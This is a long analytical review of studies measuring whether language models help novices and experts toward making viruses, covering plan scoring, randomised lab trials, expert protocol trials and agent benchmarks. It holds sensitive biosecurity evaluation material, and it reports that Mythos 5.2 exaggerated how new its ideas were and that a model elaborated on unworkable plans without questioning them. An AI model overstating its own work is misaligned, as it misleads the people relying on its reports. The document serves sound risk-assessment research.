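Unlike a VCT question, an attack plan has no agreed answer, and nobody can check it by carrying it out. Graders can only judge whether it looks plausible, so they might miss a mistake that would make it fail, or mark down an unusual approach that would have worked. Discussions between RAND's specialists lowered the scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the difference between plans written with and without a model. Presumably some specialists had noticed problems that others had missed, and there may have been more that none of them noticed.

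Scoring systems also tend to give credit for the good parts of a plan that would fail as a whole. Mouton and colleagues tried to limit this by multiplying the biology score by the operations score and taking the square root. Under this rule, a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with 3 and 3 gets 3.0. The penalty is still too small, because a plan with flawless operations (9) and completely unworkable biology (1) would also get 3.0.

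In the trial, one team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, the lowest biology score of all, because its biological details were missing, confusing or wrong. It still scored 2.37 overall, while another team, with 2.25 for biology and 1.75 for operations, scored 1.98 overall. The scoring therefore ranked a plan with almost hopeless biology above one with serious but more even flaws.

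OpenAI used a harsher rule, giving participants who missed an early step no points for the later steps that depended on it. This is realistic, because someone who fails at an early step never reaches the later ones. But Walsh points out that a person who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as a person who knew nothing. The first person is more dangerous, because a single correction might fix their plan.

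A plan can get high marks and still fail in practice. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that, in an earlier trial with novices, even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. This might somewhat reassure a developer, but it also means that an average mark can be a poor measure of how much a model helps.

If a plan has 20 steps and all of them have to be right, someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will average 80% but produce a flawless plan only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). If a model raises their accuracy on each step to 95%, their chance of producing a flawless plan rises to about 36%. Flawless plans become about 30 times as common, but the average mark makes the improvement look modest because it rises by just 15 points. Even with an average mark of 95%, nearly two-thirds of the plans contain at least one fatal mistake.

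The example assumes that mistakes are independent and always fatal, and neither will be quite true. But it suggests that researchers should report how many plans contain no fatal mistake, as well as the average mark. OpenAI's count of people who scored at least eight out of ten was a step in this direction. Researchers could also record which mistakes made the plans fail, since a mistake that any model could correct offers little protection. Walsh notes that plans with the same score may fail for different reasons, and that comparing those reasons could suggest how to prevent attacks.

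Attackers would also have to find their own mistakes, and the novices were bad at this. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants how confident they were, those who claimed to be 100% certain averaged about 45% accuracy with models and about 35% without. Models therefore made people's certainty slightly more reliable, but novices who acted whenever they felt certain would still have been wrong more than half the time.

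A written trial ends when the participant hands in the plan. In a laboratory, someone following a faulty plan might see that a step had failed, ask the model why, and try again, so a mistake that seems certain to make the plan fail might only delay them by a few weeks. They might also ruin a correctly described step through clumsiness or because they didn't recognise what they were looking at. Researchers have to watch people do laboratory work to find out which happens more often.

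## Measuring whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and let half of them use language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Access to the models did not significantly increase the number of people who finished the work, but this is limited reassurance because very few people finished in either group.

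None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biology or a related science, and the median score on a survey of laboratory experience was 3 or 4 out of 30. The participants were therefore closer to the people with a basic technical background described in OpenAI's High threshold than to the general public.

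The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with language models blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. They gained access to GPT-5 partway through the study. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group.

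There were five harmless tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- micropipetting, or measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or joining pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus that can't multiply on its own
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains

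Hong and colleagues call cell culture, cloning and virus production the core sequence. Before the trial began, they chose completion of all three as the primary outcome, the main result they would use to judge the trial.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt a task as often as they liked.

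Blind marking is easier for laboratory results than for written plans, because a tube of cells doesn't show whether the person who prepared it used a chatbot. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the groups together, and the scientists who tested them did not know who had used a model. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production fivefold after the trial, because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original one. They did this before they learned who was in which group.

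### What the participants achieved

Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The table shows the success rates for each task. The last column shows the rate with models divided by the rate without, followed by the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios consistent with the data.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
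|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

People with models had a higher success rate on every task except cloning, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, which is above the usual cutoff of 5%.

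Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). This comparison is less trustworthy than the one that includes everyone, because people who drop out may differ from people who stay, and the reasons for leaving may differ between the groups. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks.

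Still, the models probably did help with cell culture. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts rather than four.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Small trials have low power to detect small differences, so they usually find nothing significant even when such a difference exists.

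The planners of the trial thought it would have plenty of power. They used pilot simulations to estimate success rates for the three core tasks:

| Task | Planned: internet only | Planned: with models | Observed: internet only | Observed: with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

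If success on each task were independent of success on the others, multiplying the planned success rates would give a 13% chance of completing the whole sequence without models and 31% with them. The planners expected people who were good at cell culture to be good at virus production too, which raised these estimates to 18.8% and 40.4%. To have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large, they needed about 75 people in each group.

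On those assumptions, about 14 people without models and 31 with them would have completed the sequence. Only 5 without models and 4 with them did. The estimate for cell culture without models was nearly right, but cloning and virus production were far harder than expected from the pilots.

Hong and colleagues then recalculated the trial's power using the success rate they had observed in the internet group, 6.6%. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the success rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If the models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

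The confidence interval for the core sequence, 0.24 to 2.62, leads to the same conclusion. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models more than doubling it. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead.

However, the trial is more informative about the difference between the groups than about the ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. Righetti's threshold was an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus. The trial matches that threshold only loosely, because most participants were still students and the virus was harmless. But the result is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable an extra 10% of people like these participants to complete the core sequence within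 eight weeks.

In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the sequence. They were clearly wrong about the size of the difference, since 15 points is well outside the trial's interval. But they also expected models to make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial can't rule out that ratio.

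A researcher who helped run the trial writes in a post for METR that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. This is reasonable if they had expected a quarter of novices with models to succeed, but less so if they concluded from the trial that models don't help, because a ratio of 2.25 would still be a large benefit.

### Combining the five tasks

Because the planned test had so few successes to work with, Hong and colleagues added a *post-hoc* analysis, chosen after the trial, that combined the results from all five tasks. Its statistical model adjusts each task's estimate towards the others, and adjusts most where there is least data. For example, if a school's new textbook raised pass rates in four subjects but appeared to lower them in a fifth, which hardly anyone passes, the model would move the fifth result towards the other four because the apparent drop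 could be partly bad luck.

It also allows for some participants being better at laboratory work in general, which the results suggest was the case. Of the nine people in the internet group who produced the virus, five completed the whole core sequence, which includes cloning. So at least five of the nine succeeded at cloning, compared with only 14 of the 76 people in the whole internet group.

For the core sequence, the combined analysis estimates that models made success 1.32 times as likely, even though fewer people finished it with models than without. The 95% credible interval is 0.69 to 2.35, so if the statistical assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range. For a "typical" task of this kind that was not in the trial, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The analysis gives an 85.5% chance that models help at all on such a task.

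These figures are more informative than the planned test, but they depend on assumptions that the test didn't need. The most important is that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform the estimate for another. That is doubtful for cloning, because in the conversations the models gave much worse advice on it than on cell culture. If models help little with cloning, the analysis has raised the estimate for cloning too much, and therefore the estimate for the core sequence as well.

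The 1.42 figure also rests on the assumption that the five tasks are a fair sample of the work involved in making a virus. Five is a small sample, and Active Site chose them partly because they were safe and practical to run.

A post-hoc analysis deserves some suspicion because researchers can keep trying methods until they get an answer they like. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of their analysis and picked the one that best predicted results it had not been fitted to. All four gave similar combined estimates, so the overall result is less likely to depend on which version they picked. Estimates for individual tasks varied more.

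Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into smaller steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the right ones. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A group that gets more people started will therefore tend to stay ahead at every later step, even if it gets no more help.

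A further analysis looks only at how far each participant got on each task, to avoid counting the same person several times. It gives an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that people with models got further. Models therefore probably gave novices a modest advantage, more in getting started and making progress than in finishing.

### Why benchmark scores did not carry over

The participants had access to o3, which outscored most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but this did not give them a virologist's ability in the laboratory. The models seem to have helped most with cell culture, which requires careful handwork, and least with cloning, which begins with a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer. These results do not fit very well with a natural explanation, that the models supplied the knowledge but the novices lacked the physical skill.

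In that first part of cloning, participants had to decide which of 17 pieces of DNA would fit together to make each of two target products, and which method would join them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of how participants with models did on this task. The analysts reconstructed each participant's timeline from the trial's records, read the conversations with the models, and checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what they had done.

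Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each of the 60 people who requested materials had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong pieces of DNA and 4 had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only the other 29 had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) made both products. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, but many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The earlier count therefore made it look as if most people had failed at the laboratory bench.

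Of the 65 people in the model group who failed at cloning, 17 never requested materials, 31 tried a design that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable design. Physical skill could have been the main obstacle only for those with a workable design.

The 41% may overestimate how well novices would do with good advice. People who found the right design were probably more able or more careful than the rest, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the others might have failed there even with the right design. Counting only the last attempt could also exaggerate the number of design errors. Someone might have started with a good design, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the design and switched to a worse one.

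These numbers also cover only the people who had models. They help explain why those people failed, but without the same count for the internet group, we can't tell whether models made a bad design more or less likely. SecureBio also has a stake in the answer, since it wrote the virology test whose relevance the trial called into question. However, the recount improves on the original figures, because the notebooks are a better record of what people did than a list of the materials they requested.

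The conversations suggest that bad designs often resulted from the models' errors, although some participants might have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed. Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

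The novices mostly could not catch these mistakes before starting laboratory work, as an expert might have, and this is a second reason why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. Novices working with models also often did worse on written tasks than the models did alone.

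Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model users' disappointment probably didn't come only from finding the work hard.

Some participants may also have used the models badly. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models at all. Hong and colleagues report that 40% never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of the cells. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

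If poor use was the main problem, one might expect the heaviest users to have done best, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because participants chose how much to use the models and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with heavier users having nearly three times the odds of success. Participants received four hours of training, which is not much for an eight-week project. A trial could settle the matter by giving much better training to a randomly chosen group.

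Physical skill still matters, but perhaps less than sceptics assumed. In the internet group, 78% of people passed a demanding pipetting test. Those who passed typically needed eight attempts, compared with five for successful participants who had models. More than half of the internet group also kept cells alive and growing without anyone showing them how.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean very different things. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They point out that about 7,500 students a year, some of them still at school, take part in iGEM,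 a competition to engineer living things.

The trial supports the first part of this argument, but it gives less support to the idea that inexperience is a minor obstacle overall, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks. The iGEM students also have teachers and teammates, which a lone attacker might lack.

A text-based model can't give a beginner physical skill, but future models might learn the expert judgement needed to tell which of several plausible approaches will work. Current models are still relatively weak at this. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a written test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, they did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when a task required tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the best approach. Models may therefore lack some of what people call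 tacit knowledge, as do the beginners who use them.

The evidence suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem in cloning, and that novices' inability to recognise bad advice made the problem worse. The cause of failure in virus production is less clear. Nobody could start it without first succeeding at cell culture, so the figures of 12% and 18% include many people who never got to try it.

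### What the trial made easier and harder

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants' situation differed from a real attacker's in several ways, some of which may have widened the gap between the two groups while others may have narrowed it. The last column of the table is an inference about the effect of each difference.

| Feature of the trial | Effect on success | Possible effect on the models' advantage |
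|---|---|---|
| Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials | Easier | Hides any help with getting them |
| Each task stood alone, and cloning was simplified | Easier | Hides any help with joining the stages together |
| The virus was harmless and fairly simple to make | Easier | Unclear |
| Participants had eight weeks and could not study outside sessions | Harder | May hide a benefit that takes longer to appear |
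| Nobody could ask another person for help | Harder | May exaggerate it, since a model can partly replace a tutor |
| The models' safety filters were off | Easier for people with models | Exaggerates it for anyone whose model would refuse |

The first row matters most for assessing the risk of an attack. Setting up a laboratory unnoticed may be harder than anything the participants had to do, and the trial provides no information about it. Active Site also notes that the virus in its trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The trial's success rate of 5% or 6% is therefore not an estimate of the share of beginners who could make a dangerous virus at home.

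The time limit, by contrast, could make the trial understate what an attacker could achieve. Thirty-nine four-hour sessions total 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work. A determined attacker could spend a year on the project, and someone who fails in the eighth week might succeed in the twentieth. A longer trial might have found a bigger gap if the people with models were further along when time ran out, or a smaller one if the internet group had caught up.

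Motivation is harder to judge. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the programme, and attendance was high, averaging 37 of the 39 sessions. But the bonus gave them little reason to spend evenings thinking about what had gone wrong, and the rules forbade studying at home.

### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier and much smaller study had the opposite problem from the Active Site trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had no experience of wet lab work. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Each participant had to get harmless laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a task that took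 about three days.

Three of the five people in the model group completed all three days on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The laboratory then tested the finished samples and detected the product in three from the model group and two from the internet group.

On the first attempt, people with the model succeeded three times as often as people without it, but if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. For the difference to be statistically significant in a study this small, four people would have to succeed with the model and none without it, or five with it and no more than one without it.

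The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, which could have narrowed the gap by letting people succeed who would otherwise have failed. They describe the results as consistent with uplift but acknowledge that the study was too small to establish it.

The two studies show how difficult it is to choose a task. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people without a model succeeded within two attempts, which left little room for the model to improve results. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model. The Active Site trial came close to this, but almost nobody could complete the core sequence with a model either. A very hard task works well if models make an enormous difference, but a task that perhaps a third or half of people can complete without a model is better for detecting a modest benefit. In the Active Site trial, cell culture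 came closest to giving a clear answer.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that researchers should not design uplift studies around statistical power, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather watch closely how participants use the model and where they go wrong. Their own pilot shows the value of this. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The team switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, though some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

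Close observation can explain a failure, as the later analysis of the Active Site notebooks did, but it can't replace a large enough comparison. Someone who watched only the three people who succeeded in the Los Alamos model group might have credited ChatGPT with a success that those people would have had without it.

One of their suggestions is to divide the work into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. The Active Site trial did some of this by supplying the DNA for virus production, so people who failed at cloning could still attempt that step. If it had also supplied healthy cells to people who failed at cell culture, everyone could have attempted virus production, and the result would have been easier to interpret.

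### Models released since the trial

By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year. METR's post attributes the shortage of trials more to a lack of skilled staff than to a lack of money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with the $2.9 million the post gives for LAB-Bench and the $0.4 million it estimates for the Virology Capabilities Test. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while the participants were in the laboratory.

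The best available evidence about newer models is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts better. If so, more beginners would reach the bench with a workable design. For example, if all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed cloning instead of 12.

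That figure is probably near the top of the plausible range, because it assumes that everyone would have followed the better advice and done as well at the bench as the people who found a working design with the older models. Cloning is also only one of the three core tasks, and some of the 25 would have failed at cell culture or virus production. The trial's result applies to the models of mid-2025, and a repeat with current models could show a much larger benefit or another small one.

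## Testing skilled users and autonomous agents

The Active Site trial measured how language models affect beginners' performance, and its result doesn't apply to people with laboratory training. A molecular biologist might well have noticed the unworkable cloning designs that caused many of the beginners to fail.

An example with invented numbers suggests how much this could matter. Suppose a project depends on five decisions, and a model gives the right advice on each one 60% of the time. A beginner who follows all of it gets all five right about 8% of the time (0.6^5). A trained person recognises 80% of the wrong answers and asks again each time. That person gets each decision right about 88% of the time, or 0.6 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.8), and all five right about 53% of the time. The estimate for the trained person is optimistic because it assumes that asking again gives a fresh chance of a right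 answer, and a model may repeat its mistake.

However, the trained person might not have needed the model. Someone who makes each decision correctly 90% of the time alone will get all five right about 59% of the time, so relying on the model would leave them slightly worse off. The model may be most useful to people who know enough to spot a bad answer but are working outside their speciality, such as a plant geneticist attempting virology.

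Several specialists who red-teamed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in 2026 independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that the model might only seem more helpful there, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. If so, skilled users are least able to reject bad answers on the subjects where they most want help.

If trained people do benefit before beginners, a developer that waits for a trial to show that AI helps novices will learn of the danger late. Novice trials still matter, because far more people have little training. Righetti guesses that a capable AI coach would enable about 30,000 more people with doctorates to make a virus, and two million more science and engineering graduates.

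### Trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus was difficult to make, but graders could mark the protocols against a published method. They scored each protocol out of 96 and checked 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

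| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview without a human participant | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Opus 4.5 trial had its own control group of 11 people who had only the internet, and the later models shared a control group of six. People using Opus 4.5 reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as their control group. The average scores usually quoted for Mythos Preview are 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% without it, a ratio of about 1.7.

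People with Mythos Preview made fewer critical mistakes than people with Opus 4.5, even though the ratios suggest that the older model helped more. The two ratios use different control groups, and a weak control group could have raised the ratio for Opus 4.5 without the model being any better. The Opus 4.5 groups also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three.

Anthropic describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than the control group's, but none of them would have worked. The best had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. The company had decided to treat the result as notable if the average number of critical failures fell below 1.8.

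The difference between an average of 4.3 critical failures and an average of 1.8 is larger than it looks. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at all 18 points, fewer than 1% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 4.3, compared with about 15% (0.9^18) at an average of 1.8. Even a biologist who wrote a protocol without a critical failure would still have to carry it out, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts.

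The trial also provides weaker evidence about specialists than about trained people working outside their speciality. A protocol with two fatal mistakes is useless to someone who can't find them, but a virologist who can may need to correct little else.

In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans involving a biological agent that could cause a catastrophe. The scores of 0.64 and 0.37 come from the protocol trial, not this one. Outside experts judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, and even the best plans had technical gaps. The experts also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

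Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group. The graders judged how much the model had contributed, which is much harder than comparing two sets of scores. They considered the results similar to those for earlier models.

Anthropic's red-teamers, who had relevant expertise that the ten biologists lacked, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so expertise seems to have mattered more than the model did. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median red-teamer rated the model's help at 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts rated it 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody rated it 4, the score for rare insights that few experts could provide.

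### Later results on saving time

By November 2026, the newest Claude model was Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Trials with safeguards removed are therefore more relevant to misuse by an approved researcher than to misuse by a member of the public.

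thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a newer exercise in which people worked on research scenarios. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. So did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

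Sixteen hours is about two working days, so the graders' figure implies that the model made the work seven or eight times as fast. But the graders were estimating the time needed to reproduce that particular report, and a scientist without the model might have written a shorter one or dropped a bad idea early. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and saving three weeks is worth much less if the plan won't work.

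The estimates are still some evidence that the model speeds up reading and computational analysis, and they rose from one model to the next. The company also found that Mythos 5.2 exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. A specialist might catch these mistakes, but doing so would take up some of the time saved.

### Why trials with experts are hard

Experts are scarce and expensive, so the groups are small. Experts also differ from each other more than beginners do. A recent graduate and a professor with twenty years in virology might both count as experts, and the professor might do better without a model than the graduate does with one.

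Suppose that biologists' scores on a task have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 12 people in the model group and 6 in the control group, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 20 × √(1/12 + 1/6), or 10 points, so the trial would be unlikely to detect a benefit much smaller than 20 points. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, but a few weaker participants in such a small group, or the shorter deadline, could have produced the same result.

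It would help to compare experts with themselves by having each do one task with a model and a similar task without it, with half using the model first. If the differences between people's two scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial with the same 18 people would have a standard error of about 2.4 points (10 / √18). It would be hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing one doesn't teach people how to do the other.

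A larger problem is deciding what counts as success in new research. The protocol trial could be marked against a published method, but new research has no agreed answer, and neither did the attack plans in earlier trials. For the ten-person trial, Anthropic decided that one plan would be enough to show notable capability if graders found it credible, substantially uplifted by the model and distinguishable from earlier results.

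That standard is sensible for a rare and dangerous ability, but ten people are too few to rule the ability out. Even if 26% of such biologists could produce a plan of that quality, a random group of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.74^10). The trial is therefore good evidence that most PhD-level biologists could not write such a plan with Mythos Preview in 16 hours, but much weaker evidence that fewer than one in ten could.

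thezvi agrees with the company's overall judgement about Mythos 5.2 but complains that it is unclear how high the results would have to be to change it. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden improvement before it happened. Without an agreed measure of success, each model can look like a modest improvement on the last, and nobody has to say when the improvements have added up to something dangerous.

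### What agent benchmarks score

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, search databases and work through many steps without a person directing each one. On an agent benchmark, the model might have to analyse a set of measurements and submit the result for marking, rather than just explain how to do the analysis, as it might on a question-and-answer benchmark.

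Agents are another reason not to rely on results from beginners, because a beginner can't ask a bad question or misread the answer when an agent does the computer work alone. In the protocol trial, five runs of Mythos Preview as an agent scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists who used the same model. The biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone on that task, though five runs are too few to be sure.

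Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview two long tasks about planning the acquisition of a virus. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1, both above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. However, the protocols that agents wrote in the uplift trial still had between three and five fatal mistakes. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that an agent can score well on a long planning task and still write protocols that would fail.

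Some agent tests avoid this problem by requiring a model to get several things right at once. In one, the model has to design pieces of DNA that fit together as intended and also pass DNA suppliers' security checks. Mythos Preview could do either but not reliably both, and it did worse than two earlier Claude models. Scoring the two halves separately would have made the result look much more alarming.

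Other tests check a model's answers against biological measurements. In an RNA design test scored by Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos Preview had to predict how well unfamiliar sequences would function and propose better ones. Dyno had already given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos Preview's average score beat 90% of them at prediction and three-quarters of them at design, but it did not match the best person at either.

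This result is more informative than an exam score because the sequences were unpublished and the marking was objective. But the people had two to three hours, and the model was limited to a million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. A million tokens cost at most $40 at Anthropic's current rates for Mythos 5.2 in its normal mode, far less than a specialist earns in three hours. A group with money could buy many more attempts, so the test may understate what the model can do.

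### Whether agents can use specialist software

Much biological design work depends on specialised programs that are awkward for outsiders to use. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could choose and run such programs. The tests took place entirely on computers.

The researchers first asked seven models 61 questions about which program to use, both with and without a list of 53 programs to choose from. On the 32 questions about what programs do in general, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and every model did only slightly worse without it.

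The other 29 questions described a particular design task with some potential for harm, and all the models did worse on these. Refusals and filters explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues caution that these questions may simply have been harder than the others.

In the second part, agents had to operate two programs. One predicts which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system. The researchers gave the agents a published paper and its software, removed the tables of results, and asked them to recalculate the missing numbers and combine them into one score. Agents had to find the right files, edit the code and identify the relevant mutations. They got credit only if their score was within 0.01 of the correct one.

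Many of the models that attempted this task succeeded often but not always. When an agent failed, it was often because of one small mistake in a sensible approach. Lee and colleagues think that a person who checked the work and asked questions could prevent many of these failures, even without knowing the program. They did not test this, but if they are right, the results of agents working alone understate what a careful user could achieve with an agent's help.

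The second program designs new proteins. The researchers checked whether the agent had taken reasonable steps to redesign a known protein, but not whether the new protein would function. A good score therefore shows that an agent can run the software, which is much easier than designing a protein that works. Agents were again inconsistent, and their reliability depended on the protein.

Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological information in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of expertise. More detail helped with some tasks but not others. Many of the mistakes were in handling data and code, which biological knowledge does little to prevent. A biologist may therefore get less out of an agent than their expertise would suggest, at least on tasks where the obstacle is software.

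The study left the models' safeguards on and counted a refusal or a blocked request as a failure. The researchers expected Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to be among the most capable of the seven models, but neither completed any attempt with one of the two viral proteins. Those failures are therefore little evidence about the two models' ability.

Even so, progress has probably been fast. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI test in which a specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time at a task using a program that predicts protein structures, while o1 never succeeded. The tasks were different, but agents clearly no longer fail almost every time. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report similarly found that models with search and coding tools could increasingly automate parts of sensitive laboratory work, such as designing plasmids (small rings of DNA that biologists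 use to carry genes) and writing feasible protocols.

### Who did the laboratory work

An agent's design cannot harm anyone until it is physically made. In December 2025, OpenAI described an experiment that came closer to testing that step. Working with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI asked GPT-5 to improve a standard, harmless procedure for molecular cloning. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists tried them in the laboratory and reported the results, and GPT-5 used those results to propose more changes. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

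Unlike a written test, this result shows that a model can learn from real experiments and improve a real procedure. It doesn't show how much the model helped the scientists, because no comparison group tried to improve the procedure without it. The 79-fold gain is in the number of correct clones, so a laboratory that already gets enough clones from the standard procedure would not finish its project 79 times sooner.

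The scientists' skill mattered even though GPT-5 supplied the ideas. If a beginner had done the experiments, some good ideas would have failed because of poor pipetting, and those results would have misled the model. Trained users therefore have another advantage over novices when an agent depends on experimental results, because they produce more reliable ones.

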